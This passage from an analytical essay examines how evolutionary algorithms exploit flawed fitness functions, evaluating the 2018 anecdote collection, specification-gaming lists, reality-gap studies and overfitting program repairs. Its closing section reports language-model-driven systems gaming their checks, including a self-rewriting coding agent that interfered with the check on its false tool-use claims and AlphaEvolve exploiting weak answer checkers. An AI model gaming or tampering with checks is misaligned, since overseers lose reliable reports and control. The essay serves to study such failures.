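A search would not have helped much either, because researchers used different words. Sims wrote of energy leaks and bugs, Thompson of a circuit entwined with physics, Feldt of an explorative tool, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues of novel solutions. The nearest thing to a common term was "debugging", but it never became one that people could look up. Sims described exploitation as a way of debugging a simulator in 1994, Mansanne and colleagues called evolutionary algorithms debuggers in 1999, and Lehman and colleagues named one of their four categories "unintended debugging" in 2018. The term also covers only part of the phenomenon, since Krcah's creatures toppled without any bug in his simulator.

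Researchers did name another nuisance, bloat, in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. The programs kept growing and filled up with code that did nothing. This useless code protects a program's offspring from harmful mutations. If a program has only 10 instructions and all of them matter, every mutation hits one that matters, but if the same 10 sit in a program of 100, only one mutation in ten does. Like loopholes, bloat arises when selection favours something the programmer did not want, but it is not itself a loophole because the extra code does not raise the program's own score.

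Lehman and colleagues cite work from 1994 on why useless code spreads (bloat), a 1998 paper called *Fitness causes bloat*, a 2006 comparison of methods for controlling bloat and a 2009 review of theories about it. Researchers could build on one another's results because bloat had one name and looked much the same in everyone's experiments. Loopholes looked different every time, so it is hard to see what a creature that falls over, a sleeping program and a pile of impossible rocks have in common until somebody compares what the designer wanted with what the score measured.

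Many of the individual events were therefore unpublished. Nobody reading the scientific literature before 2018 could have learned that networks had cheated a memory test by eating every other object, and Lehman and colleagues cite no earlier account of Punch's impossible carbon. The phenomenon itself had reached print, but reports of it were scattered and had no shared name for it. By 1999, two sentences from Sims and a proverb from Mansanne and colleagues had stated the general lesson in places where few people who needed it would look.

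## The 2018 collection and what it can show

Before 2018, anyone who wanted to compare loopholes had to look in computer graphics, geophysics and software engineering, or know whom to ask. Lehman and colleagues collected more than a dozen in one article, along with legitimate surprises and parallels with biology. They gathered the material by asking people for stories, which limits what anyone can infer from it.

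### Ninety submissions

The organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists. Clune told Software Engineering Daily that anyone who had seen evolution, or any other kind of optimisation, do something surprising in their own laboratory could send in a description and become an author of the paper. The organisers received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Every co-author of a chosen submission became a co-author of the article, and the journal version lists 53 names.

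Clune said they had borrowed the crowdsourcing method from another recent paper, apparently a 2016 review of artificial life on the Web led by Tim Taylor, with Clune and Charles Ofria among its co-authors. Clune described the alternative as one person or a small team interviewing everyone who had worked in an area and writing up the results. Crowdsourcing was quicker. The offer of authorship gave busy people a reason to write down an old story, but no reason to report that nothing odd had ever happened to them.

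If each submission contained one story, the organisers accepted about 36 per cent. That is almost the same as the 35.5 per cent acceptance rate of the University of Wyoming's juried student exhibition, which features in one of the collection's stories. The judges accepted a set of evolved images that Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune had entered, and gave it an award. The collection is a poor guide to the average evolutionary run, just as a juried exhibition is a poor guide to how well the average student paints.

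### What "fact-checked" meant

In the abstract, Lehman and colleagues call the article a "written, fact-checked collection", and in the discussion they say they wanted to validate the stories with the original scientists. The check seems to have been that someone who took part in the experiment supplied the account and became a co-author of the article. Neither their description of the method nor Clune's interview contains any mention of someone rerunning an experiment, reading the old code or looking for a second witness.

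This is still better than a story told over beers. A participant is unlikely to mistake the goal of the experiment, as the podcast's interviewer did with Karl Sims's falling creatures. But participants' accounts can differ. Patryk Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter co-wrote both the original paper on the game Q\*bert and the collection, and the two accounts differ on whether the game counted a lost life.

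One well-known story in the collection is second-hand. Adrian Thompson, who evolved the circuit that worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, is not among the 53 authors. Lehman and colleagues cite his 1996 paper and present his story as an earlier parallel to Babak Hodjat's compact solutions. Readers can check that paper, so this account may be more reliable than some of the first-hand ones.

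Some of the stories are easier for an outsider to check than others. The collection links to videos of Sims's falling creatures, Peter Krcah's pole-vaulters and both Q\*bert exploits, but the only support for William Punch's story about carbon atoms is his own account. Published work supports only part of the story about Sara Mitri's robots. Mitri and her colleagues rewarded small wheeled robots for finding food, and the robots could signal with a blue light. When the researchers selected for competition, they expected the robots to leave their lights off to avoid helping rivals. Some robots lit up anyway and then drove behind the food, where the others could not see them. Lehman and colleagues cite published work for the experiments but only a personal communication for the hiding.

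A small change of wording shows how much a reader has to take on trust. NERO is a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them, but during development the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers*, a post on the science-humour website Improbable Research, quotes this story from the preprint's second version, which gives the cause as "apparently a little-known bug" in the game engine. A later version drops "apparently". Someone may have confirmed the cause, or an author may just have tightened the sentence.

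### From preprint to journal

The preprint came out in March 2018, with a second version dated 29 March, and *Artificial Life* published the article in 2020. Lehman and colleagues made substantive changes between the preprint and the published article.

The organisers renamed two of the categories. When they spoke to Software Engineering Daily in 2018, the interviewer used the headings "selection gone wild" and "automated bug discovery", which later became "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging". The newer names are more accurate, since selection worked as usual in all of these cases and the mistake was in a score that a person had written. The organisers also added material on bloat and on evolution that switches off its own mutations.

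The discussion also grew between versions. The early one covers the value of digital evolution to biology, the lessons for AI safety and a parallel with the laboratory breeding of proteins. The later one adds practical advice, a proposal for a survey, and the claim that the academic literature leaves out the phenomenon, with three reasons why. So this explanation was partly an afterthought. Journal reviewers may have prompted it, though Lehman and colleagues do not say so.

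They give a total of 32, but the count for each category depends on whether one counts headings or the separate projects under them, since some headings cover several. The heading on absurdly thick lenses, for example, also includes Punch's carbon and the piles of impossible rock. The table gives both counts.

| Category | What happened | Headings | Separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score did not capture what the experimenter wanted | 5 | 10 |
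| Unintended debugging | Evolution exposed a fault in the software or hardware | 6 | 8 |
| Exceeded expectations | The solution was valid and better or stranger than expected | 8 | 10 |
| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | about 8 | about 9 |

That makes about 27 headings or 37 projects, so the published figure of 32 must come from a counting rule somewhere between the two. Even by the higher count, only 18 projects fall in the categories where loopholes belong, and at least two of those are doubtful. One is David Moriarty's robot arm with the dead motor, because the fault made its task harder.

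The other is a robot arm that Pierre Ecarlat, Antoine Cully and their colleagues used to look for ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. Evolution found a way to hit the box so that it forced the fingers apart and stuck between them, after which the arm could carry it almost anywhere. This spoiled the test of a disabled gripper, but the arm really was moving the box and no one had made a programming error, so the case would fit just as well among the valid surprises.

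Loopholes make up a little under half of the collection. The rest includes work that its creators were proud of. Professional designers had told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He scored evolved designs for a flat top, for staying upright under a load and for low weight, among other things, and someone built one of the results, which has been in use for nearly two decades. Stories like this are good evidence that evolution can be inventive, but they don't show how often a fitness function goes wrong.

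Even the entries on biology are a mixed group. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin on its back that did nothing. The fin was the remnant of a large block that had arisen early and later got in the way. Because the algorithm could shrink a body part but never delete one, the block had shrunk to the smallest allowed size and moved to where it did least harm. A restriction in the program had produced what looks like a vestigial organ.

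### Many groups, no rate

The collection does establish that loopholes were not confined to one laboratory or one simulator. The researchers who contributed the loophole stories give addresses in at least seven countries, and the stories span more than twenty years and cover evolved animals, aircraft brakes, seismic surveys and board games. Even if a few of the accounts are embellished, the rest are enough to support the point.

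The groups are less independent than this variety suggests. Clune or Misevic co-authored the research behind about eight of the 37 projects, including Nick Cheney's vibrating robots, the networks that ate every other object, the elbow-walking robot and the doubled genomes. Such overlap is natural when people send out a call and their friends answer it, but it means the collection describes one well-connected part of the field better than the rest.

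The collection can't show how often loopholes happen, because it doesn't count the projects that went as planned. The organisers also chose the stories for how interesting they were, and the contributors reported their own experiences, sometimes two decades later.

Suppose the people on the mailing lists had carried out 10,000 projects between them, a number invented for illustration.

| | If surprises are rare | If surprises are common |
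|---|---|---|
| Projects (invented) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Projects with a surprise worth telling (invented) | 100, or 1% | 6,000, or 60% |
| Share of those that someone sends in (invented) | 90% | 1.5% |
| Submissions | 90 | 90 |
| Anecdotes chosen | 32 | 32 |

The organisers would have published the same 32 stories in either case. If N is the number of projects, p the share with a surprise and s the share of surprises that reach the organisers, then

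submissions = N × p × s

Ninety submissions from 10,000 projects is a rate of 0.9 per cent. That rate is the share of projects with a surprise (p) multiplied by the share of those projects that submitted one (s), so p could be anything from 0.9 per cent to 100 per cent.

Calls on mailing lists do not get a response from nine in ten of the people with something to say, so the smallest values of p are probably too low. If only one surprise in ten reached the organisers, p would be 9 per cent with 10,000 projects and 45 per cent with 2,000. But this conclusion depends on guesses about how many people answer such calls and how many projects there were, and the anecdotes contribute only the figure of 90.

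A few entries in the collection report how many runs produced the surprise and out of how many. Richard Lenski and his colleagues studied how complex abilities evolve by running many populations of digital organisms and watching for one difficult operation, which checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved it. In several of them the path included harmful mutations, and in two cases a mutation halved the organism's fitness before a later one completed the operation. Lenski's team could report these figures because the surprise occurred within the populations they were counting. Among the loopholes, Krcah's static towers turned up "occasionally", and most of the other stories give no frequency at all.

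### Is surprise common?

Lehman and colleagues call the section that contains the anecdotes "Routine Creative Surprise in Digital Evolution" and write that the diversity of the anecdotes highlights how "common and widespread" surprising results are. A varied set of stories can show that surprises turn up in many places, but not that they turn up in a large share of projects, as "common" implies. In the abstract they suggest that surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems", but the collection is weak evidence for this because the call asked only for systems that had surprised someone.

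The 2018 collection also includes a theoretical argument for how a program can surprise its author. Computer scientists have proved that the outcome of many programs can't be known without running them. This answers sceptics who think surprise is impossible, but it doesn't make surprise likely, because an outcome can be unpredictable without being surprising. For example, nobody can know the millionth digit of pi without calculating it or looking it up, but no digit would be a surprise.

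The researchers' general remarks are better evidence of how common loopholes are. Clune says that badly chosen scores cause trouble almost daily. Misevic told Software Engineering Daily that anybody who has tried to program a simulation has had something strange happen and found a bug behind it. In 1999 the French team with the seismic data already quoted a proverb about evolution finding the bugs in a fitness function. These people worked on different problems at different times, and a proverb arises only when the same thing has happened to many people. This is still testimony, much of it from the same enthusiasts, but it is about frequency. Loopholes are probably common in evolutionary computation, though the 32 anecdotes are not the reason to believe it.

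Lehman and colleagues also expect some readers to find the results less surprising than the experimenters did. They attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after an event, that one could have predicted it, and conclude that experimenters are "well situated to objectively report" on their own surprise.

The bias is real, and one of their stories illustrates it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wanted to see whether evolution would find a well-known design by Valentino Braitenberg, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot steers towards the light. Many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning in lopsided circles, and some drove in backwards. Analysis showed that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while Braitenberg's design needed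 a delicate balance between the two wheels. Once a reader knows that, spinning seems the obvious result.

But the experimenters know the outcome too, and many were looking back over years. Hindsight should make them underrate their original surprise, while years of retelling the story would make them overrate it. What they did at the time is therefore better evidence than their memory of how they felt. Watson and Ficici had made Braitenberg's design their research question. Hodjat's team tested a solution on every possible input because they thought it was an exploit. Ofria built a filter to keep copying rates flat, which he would hardly have done if he had foreseen that organisms would evade it.

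The argument about hindsight matters less for loopholes than Lehman and colleagues suppose, because comparing the score with the task's purpose is enough to identify a loophole, whether or not anyone was surprised.

### The missing survey

Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of practitioners to measure how often they experience surprise. They add that the survey, like the anecdotes, would depend on self-reports. No one appears to have carried it out.

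A survey of surprise might also miss how often loopholes occur, which matters most to an engineer. Clune says that people who work with these algorithms learn to "plan for iteration and failure". A researcher who has learned this may meet as many loopholes as a beginner but be surprised by few of them.

A better question would leave out feelings and supply the missing denominator. One example is "In how many of your last five projects did a candidate score well without doing what you wanted?" Specifying the last five projects prevents people from choosing their best story, and a reply of "none" would count as much as any other.

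The organisers of such a survey would still have to follow up with people who did not reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they write to 200 researchers and 60 reply, of whom 45 (75 per cent) report at least one loophole. The true share among all 200 would be 22.5 per cent if none of the 140 silent researchers had met a loophole, and 92.5 per cent if all of them had. Any survey would also miss loopholes that researchers had failed to notice. But even a rough survey would be better evidence of how common loopholes are than another 32 stories.

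### An earlier list

Lehman and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a collection of such anecdotes before. But in 2015 Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI risk, started a thread on the discussion site LessWrong to gather examples of AI systems behaving badly.

Readers' examples included Sims's block creatures. One comment quoted his 1994 sentence about creatures that gain speed by falling over, and added from memory that the winners in the first version of the software had grown very tall and toppled towards the target. When someone queried the name Karl Sims, a reply quoted a long passage from Katherine Hayles's essay on his work.

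That passage contains two loopholes that the 2018 collection leaves out. Some creatures evolved paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, because of a bug in how the simulator handled conservation of momentum. In the contests for a cube, others evolved to be so tall that they could fall on it before their opponents reached it. Sims responded by making taller creatures start farther back.

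The thread weakens the claim to be first but does not refute it. It was a public collection of stories about optimisation going wrong, began more than two years before the preprint came out, and preserved cases that the later collection missed. But it was a web discussion about AI in general, and its contributors were mostly repeating what they had read or half remembered. Lehman and colleagues can fairly claim the first collection in a journal, and the first made up mainly of eyewitness accounts.

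### Readers and later use

The preprint found readers outside the field. Improbable Research, which runs the Ig Nobel Prizes, posted about it within weeks, after a reader sent it in. The post is almost entirely quotation from the abstract and the story of the wall-climbing robots. The "duh" in its title is close to the reaction that Lehman and colleagues had tried to prevent with their remarks on hindsight. The podcast interview also dates from 2018. Much of this attention was for the comedy, which was why the stories had lasted.

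People concerned with AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, had a more practical use for the stories. Lehman and colleagues had invited this in the first version of the collection by pointing out that AI safety researchers worry about reward functions that look sensible but produce perverse results. Lehman followed up in 2019 with a paper on the obstacles to using evolution safely in the real world, which the later version of the collection cites when it advises careful supervision.

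In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of examples of what she called specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. She combined several existing lists and credited her sources. She took loopholes from the collection, such as the creatures that fall over, the program that returns an empty list and the distant move that crashed its opponents at tic-tac-toe. She set them beside cases from other kinds of machine learning, including a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the course. Bentley's table and the other legitimate surprises did not meet her definition.

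Krakovna's list made the loopholes easier to find and gave them a name that was not tied to evolution. It added no independent evidence for the examples she took from the collection, since an anecdote that appears in both still comes from the same person. The list has grown because Krakovna invited readers to send in more examples. Like the 2018 call, her invitation draws reports of projects where something went wrong and misses the rest.

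## Whether silence held back systematic study

Researchers can hardly build on scattered reports with no shared name, so they might have studied loopholes sooner if more of the stories had been published. For a systematic study, an engineer whose robots scored well by falling forward would have to name the failure, report how often it appeared (say, in 12 of 40 runs), and then change the score or the simulator to see whether it became less common.

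The claim that silence held such work back rests on four premises:

1. Before 2018, researchers had done little systematic study of loopholes.
2. The people who could have done it lacked the cases, because the cases were not in print.
3. With the cases in front of them, some of these people would have done it.
4. Nothing else would have stopped them.

The premise that researchers lacked cases to study looks weak for people inside the field. Jeff Clune says that badly chosen scores cause trouble almost daily, so a laboratory like his could have counted its own loopholes without reading about anyone else's. Outsiders who never went to the conferences, such as statisticians or software testers, had no cases of their own to count.

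No one can test whether publishing the stories in the 1990s would have led to more systematic study. But two areas of evolutionary computation did study a kind of loophole before 2018, and comparing them with the others can suggest what made that possible. The comparison cannot prove causes, because it has only two such areas and they were chosen for having succeeded.

### Robots that worked only in the simulator

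In evolutionary robotics, researchers often evolve a robot's controller in a simulator and then load the best one onto a real robot. The reality gap is the difference between how the robot behaves in simulation and in reality. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested one way of narrowing it. They worked at Sussex, in the community that the anthropologist Lars Risan had observed the year before.

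Researchers studying whether simulation could be trusted started from a warning and mixed published results, not from a stock of funny failures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are hard to simulate. One group had evolved controllers on a very crude model of a Lego robot and found that the real robot behaved quite differently. Another group's controllers transferred badly to a small robot called Khepera, but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on the real machine. Failures like these reached print easily because they answered the question the researchers were asking.

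Jakobi and his colleagues built a simulation of the Khepera, a robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, from measurements of how its motors and sensors behaved. They evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they ran evolution five times with no random noise in the simulator, five times with the amount measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. They loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot and scored the 30 runs on how close the robot's behaviour came to the ideal and how well it matched the simulation. The match varied with the amount of noise and was very good when the noise was realistic.

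An invented example shows why noise can matter. Suppose one controller scores 100 if a sensor reading is within one unit of the true value, and otherwise crashes and scores 0. A more cautious controller always scores 70. Without noise every reading is exact, so the fragile controller scores higher. If the readings instead follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of two units, only about 38 per cent of them fall within one unit of it. The fragile controller then averages 38, and selection favours the cautious one, the one that would work on a real robot. Too much noise could create another loophole, because a controller might, for example, come to depend on random jolts to get out of corners, and the real robot would stay stuck.

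This experiment barely meets the definition of systematic study. It has a named phenomenon, a known total and three conditions to compare, but only five runs for each combination of task and noise level, and the researchers marked the behaviour subjectively. They acknowledge that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. Others had experimented with noise before them. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, from 1998, cites a 1990 study of how to add it to simulators.

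Later work makes the link with loopholes explicit. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who contributed to the 2018 collection and to the study of forgetting in which networks ate every other object, studied the reality gap for years. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) write that evolution tends to push simulators to their limits and over-exploit their bugs. They commonly see simulated robots "explode" (their joints come apart) because this lets the main body travel at high speed. Their team tried three physics libraries, and none brought a notable gain in accuracy.

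Mouret, Sylvain Koos and Stéphane Doncieux therefore gave up on correcting the simulator and tried to learn where it was wrong. They published the transferability approach in full in 2013. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers evolve behaviours in simulation and try a small number of them on the real robot.
2. For each one, they measure how far the real result departs from the simulated one.
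3. A learning program uses these measurements to predict, for any other simulated behaviour, how well the simulator can be trusted.
4. Selection then favours behaviours that combine a high simulated score with a high predicted chance of working in reality.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis argue that it is easier to learn a simulator's limits than to correct them. If a simulator leaves out air resistance, 20 tests on a robot will not be enough to work out the missing physics. But many of the behaviours they call "cheating", such as explosions and impossible jumps, are easy to recognise and dismiss.

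The team tried the approach on a four-legged robot. For the best behaviours found this way, the simulated and real scores differed by less than 10 per cent. When the team instead put the best performer from simulation on the robot, the difference was more than 100 per cent. A gait that covers 100 centimetres in simulation and 45 on the floor, for example, has a gap of about 122 per cent of the real distance.

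Unlike most of the repairs in the 2018 collection, this method does not require anyone to know what the bug is. Selection avoids a rounding error and a badly modelled floor in the same way, because both make the simulator's predictions wrong. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also propose simulators that give a confidence estimate with each score. One way to build them would be to use an online database where many users record what a simulator predicted and what the real robot then did. Because the database would include ordinary results as well as loopholes, it could also be used to estimate how often loopholes occur.

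### Repairs that passed the tests

In program repair, hundreds of loopholes were in print for three years, reported as successes. GenProg's developers announced in 2012 that the tool had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs, and they put the patches and the testing software online. Qi, Long and colleagues, a rival group at MIT, checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They applied each patch, ran the patched program on the original test inputs and compared the output with the correct one.

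They called a patch plausible if the program gave the right output for every test input, and correct if it really repaired the bug. They also examined the related tools RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
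| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

About three-quarters of the GenProg patches failed the tests they were supposed to have passed. Qi and colleagues traced this to what they call weak proxies, tests that check something easier than the correct output. GenProg's trouble with crashes in PHP was one example, and libtiff, a library for handling image files, was another. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had reported a normal exit. As a result, GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches, 137 of which produced wrong output.

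The plausible patches were not much better. Of GenProg's 110, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Typically, a test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, and GenProg removed the feature. In one program, the faulty code was a check against numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that could let an attacker run their own code.

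Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, to test how much GenProg's elaborate search added. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2.

They also checked whether better tests would help. They repaired the testing software, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. After the researchers added tests to catch those too, it produced none. Following Weimer's advice to ask whether the empty program can pass a test would have prevented many bad patches, but it would not have helped GenProg find good ones.

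Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GenProg's search space may have contained few correct patches. Their own tool, SPR, could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. Second, the fitness function gave the search little guidance. Most of the programs failed just one test, so a half-finished repair scored no better than the original program and selection could not favor it.

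While these results stood, researchers relied on them in further work. Weimer, who had helped to create GenProg, and two colleagues studied how easily programmers could maintain a selection of its patches. They found that the programmers were as accurate with these as with human repairs and needed less effort. Qi and colleagues found no sign that any of the programmers had noticed that the patches were wrong. Most of the patches just deleted something, which makes the finding less surprising.

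Also in 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured the same weakness in a controlled experiment. One of the team, Claire Le Goues, had helped create GenProg. They borrowed the term "overfitting" from machine learning, where it means that a program does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. They also borrowed the usual way of detecting it, which is to hold some examples back from training.

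Smith and colleagues used 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had submitted in an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two separate sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the task description and one mostly generated automatically. In the main experiment, they gave a repair tool all or a sample of the instructor's tests, then ran the other set on the program it produced.

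One assignment was to write a program that returns the middle of three numbers. A student's program was nearly right but sometimes gave no answer. For this example, the researchers gave GenProg the automatic tests, and one of its repairs made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first.

| Input | Correct answer | Student's program | GenProg's repair | Among GenProg's tests? |
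|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | no answer | 1 | yes |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 | no |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | no |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | no |

Only one of GenProg's six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the right answer. The repaired program therefore passed all six tests, up from five, but it passed five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six.

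In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues ran each tool on 778 of the faulty versions, with four different amounts of the instructor's tests and 20 attempts at each combination, for 62,240 attempts per tool. In about 26 per cent of its attempts, GenProg found a patch that passed the tests it was given. The median patch passed 75 per cent of the held-out tests. Patches improved when the tool had a more complete set of tests. For programs that already passed most tests, both tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

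The students' final versions also overfitted, failing many of the held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The experiment used programs of only 13 to 24 lines, and Smith and colleagues warn that the numbers may not carry over to large software. Qi and colleagues' patches came from large software, so the two studies make up for each other's main weakness.

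Other researchers soon took up the subject. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), Durieux, Martinez and colleagues rewrote GenProg and Kali for Java, and one of them judged each patch by hand. They posted the judgements online so that readers could disagree. Qi and colleagues, citing an early version of the paper, report that only 8 of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct.

Before the study by Smith and colleagues, researchers seldom judged a repair tool by whether its patches were correct and instead counted the patches that passed all the tests, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). Afterwards, several groups built tools that generate extra tests to expose bad patches, and others trained programs to predict which patches are wrong. By 2018, researchers were comparing ways of judging correctness, as *On Reliability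 of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes. Depending on the study, a tool's inventors either inspected the patches themselves or used independent tests. In 2025, the conference that had published the paper by Qi and colleagues included a talk on it as a most influential paper.

The problem lasted because extra tests have a limit. A program can easily generate test inputs, but it also needs the correct outputs. Where the old program worked, its own output can be used, so the tests can catch a patch that breaks something. But the generator has no correct output for the cases the old program got wrong, so an incomplete repair may pass.

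### What these areas had that others lacked

The table sets the four studies beside the 2018 collection.

| Work | Name for the phenomenon | Count against a total | Conditions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in robot simulation, 1995 | Reality gap | 30 runs, marked by the researchers | Three noise levels, two tasks |
| Transferability, 2013 | Reality gap | Gap in score, measured on a real robot | With and without the method |
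| Published patches, 2015 | Plausible but incorrect patch | 5 correct patches out of 414 | Three tools and one that only deletes |
| Student programs, 2015 | Overfitting | Share of held-out tests passed | Amount and source of tests, tools and students |
| The 2018 collection | Four categories of surprise | None | None |

Researchers had therefore done some systematic study of loopholes in these two areas, but they had neglected those in evolved creatures, game players and most of the other cases in the collection.

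In both areas, something outside the fitness function could show that a high score was misleading. A robot that walked in simulation fell over on a real floor, and a patch that passed its tests failed new ones. Peter Krcah's toppling poles existed only in the simulator, so he had no such check. He had to look at them and decide that they were not jumping.

A researcher could easily have rewarded jumpers by one measure and judged the winners by another that selection never used, such as the height that all the blocks cleared at once. The researcher could then have measured the gap between the two and compared it across fitness functions. Smith and colleagues did the same with tests. Any laboratory that evolved creatures in the 1990s could have tried this without hearing anecdotes from anyone else.

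Qi and colleagues say they could study the program repair tool GenProg only because its patches and testing software were available. They also wanted to include PAR, another well-known repair tool of the same period, but could not get its patches despite repeated requests to its creators. This is the best evidence for a version of the claim that silence held back systematic study, but the missing patches were data, and an amusing story about PAR would not have replaced them.

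López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out in their work on reproducibility that anyone who reuses a study's original code may also repeat its mistakes. RSRepair's developers had used GenProg's testing software, and only 5 of the 75 RSRepair patches for libtiff that Qi and colleagues examined were plausible. Sharing the software spread the loophole to a second tool, but it also allowed outsiders to find the loophole in both.

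Systematic study also needs someone with a reason to do it. Qi and colleagues were building competing tools, and they report that one of these, Prophet, correctly repaired 14 of the same bugs, against GenProg's 2. That competition gave them a reason to go through 414 patches, but it is also a reason to read their findings with caution. For each wrong patch they analysed, however, they wrote and released a test that exposes the fault, so others can check their findings. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, had a GenProg author on the team. Independent tests seem to have mattered more than independent researchers, since a held-out test gives the same result whoever runs it.

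None of the four studies depended on published anecdotes. Jakobi and colleagues had Brooks's warning and other groups' results, and Qi and colleagues had a folder of patches. Published warnings did not lead to studies by themselves. Karl Sims's warning about simulator bugs and the proverb about fitness functions were both in print by 1999, and Weimer's keynote came out two years before the paper by Qi and colleagues, but none of the three gave readers cases to count.

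### Other explanations for the neglect

Lehman and colleagues themselves mention a possible explanation other than silence when they write that researchers treated the results as obstacles, fixed the bugs and refocused the experiments. Most of the fixes in their collection are quick. Mouret's team randomised the order of the food, Nick Cheney's raised the minimum size of a body, and each could then return to its research. The two areas that studied their loopholes had no quick fix, which gave researchers a reason to investigate them. Better physics libraries did not close the reality gap, and better tests left GenProg with no patches at all.

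This explanation fits the contrast better than any other, but it does not cover every case. Charles Ofria's organisms got past two versions of his filter before he found a third that worked. Despite this considerable trouble, the result was a story rather than a study of how evolving programs get round tests. Ofria wanted to learn about robustness, and he could do that once his filter worked.

Bugs also have different causes, which is another explanation for the lack of systematic study. A braking force that rolls over to zero has little in common with a pole that topples, so studying the cause of one would not help people with the other. But the transferability approach and held-out tests measure the gap between the score and what the designer wanted, whatever the cause. Robotics researchers found a general method even though simulator bugs differ between laboratories as much as other bugs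 do.

The effect of lacking a shared term is harder to assess. The terms "reality gap" and "overfitting" let people find one another's work, much as "bloat" did in genetic programming. Anyone who knew "overfitting" from machine learning also knew that the remedy begins with holding back some of the data. But a name can result from research as easily as cause it, and the dates do not settle which came first here.

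This explanation is largely compatible with the one based on silence. People name a pattern after seeing several instances side by side, and the stories were scattered. Victoria Krakovna, for example, gathered cases from several earlier lists under the name "specification gaming". Silence may well have delayed a common vocabulary, and this is the most plausible way it did harm.

Low stakes may also have held back systematic study. A block creature that falls over harms nobody, and the students whose programs crashed at five-in-a-row lost only a game. Even in robotics, as Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis point out, not every experiment needs an accurate simulator. Faulty physics hardly mattered when they used evolution to show that encouraging a variety of behaviours helps. A patch that reopens a security hole could do more harm. Yet Jakobi's Khepera was a toy-sized robot avoiding cardboard cylinders,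 and the stakes there were no higher than in most of the collection. The risk was to the method's credibility, because researchers who promised working robots had to deliver some.

These explanations overlap, and no one has tried to separate them by, for example, asking researchers why they dropped a particular loophole. Judging by the two areas, quick fixes and the lack of an outside check probably did more than silence to keep insiders from studying loopholes. Silence probably mattered more for outsiders, though nobody knows how many of them would have studied loopholes if they had heard about them.

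### Loopholes in evolution with language models

If silence was the main obstacle, systematic study should follow open reporting. A recent branch of evolutionary computation offers an early test. Its researchers use a language model, a program trained to produce text, to write new candidates instead of relying on random mutation. A fitness function still scores the candidates, so they can still score well without doing what the designers intended.

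*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and colleagues, including Clune, describes a system that evolves programs for writing software. Each program can rewrite its own code, and the researchers keep an archive of the results and score them on standard programming tasks. In a separate experiment, they used the system to reduce the programs' false claims about which tools they had used, and one program improved its score by interfering with the check instead of correcting the behaviour. They reported this as a case study in an appendix, which does not show how often it would happen over many runs.

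Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to programs and keeps those that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems. In the main text, they discuss a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploits weaknesses in the program that checks its answers. For instance, if a condition must hold at every point of a line but the checker tests only some of them, a function can pass the check and break the condition in between. They use particular problems to illustrate a practical lesson about writing careful checkers, but do not report how often the cheating occurs.

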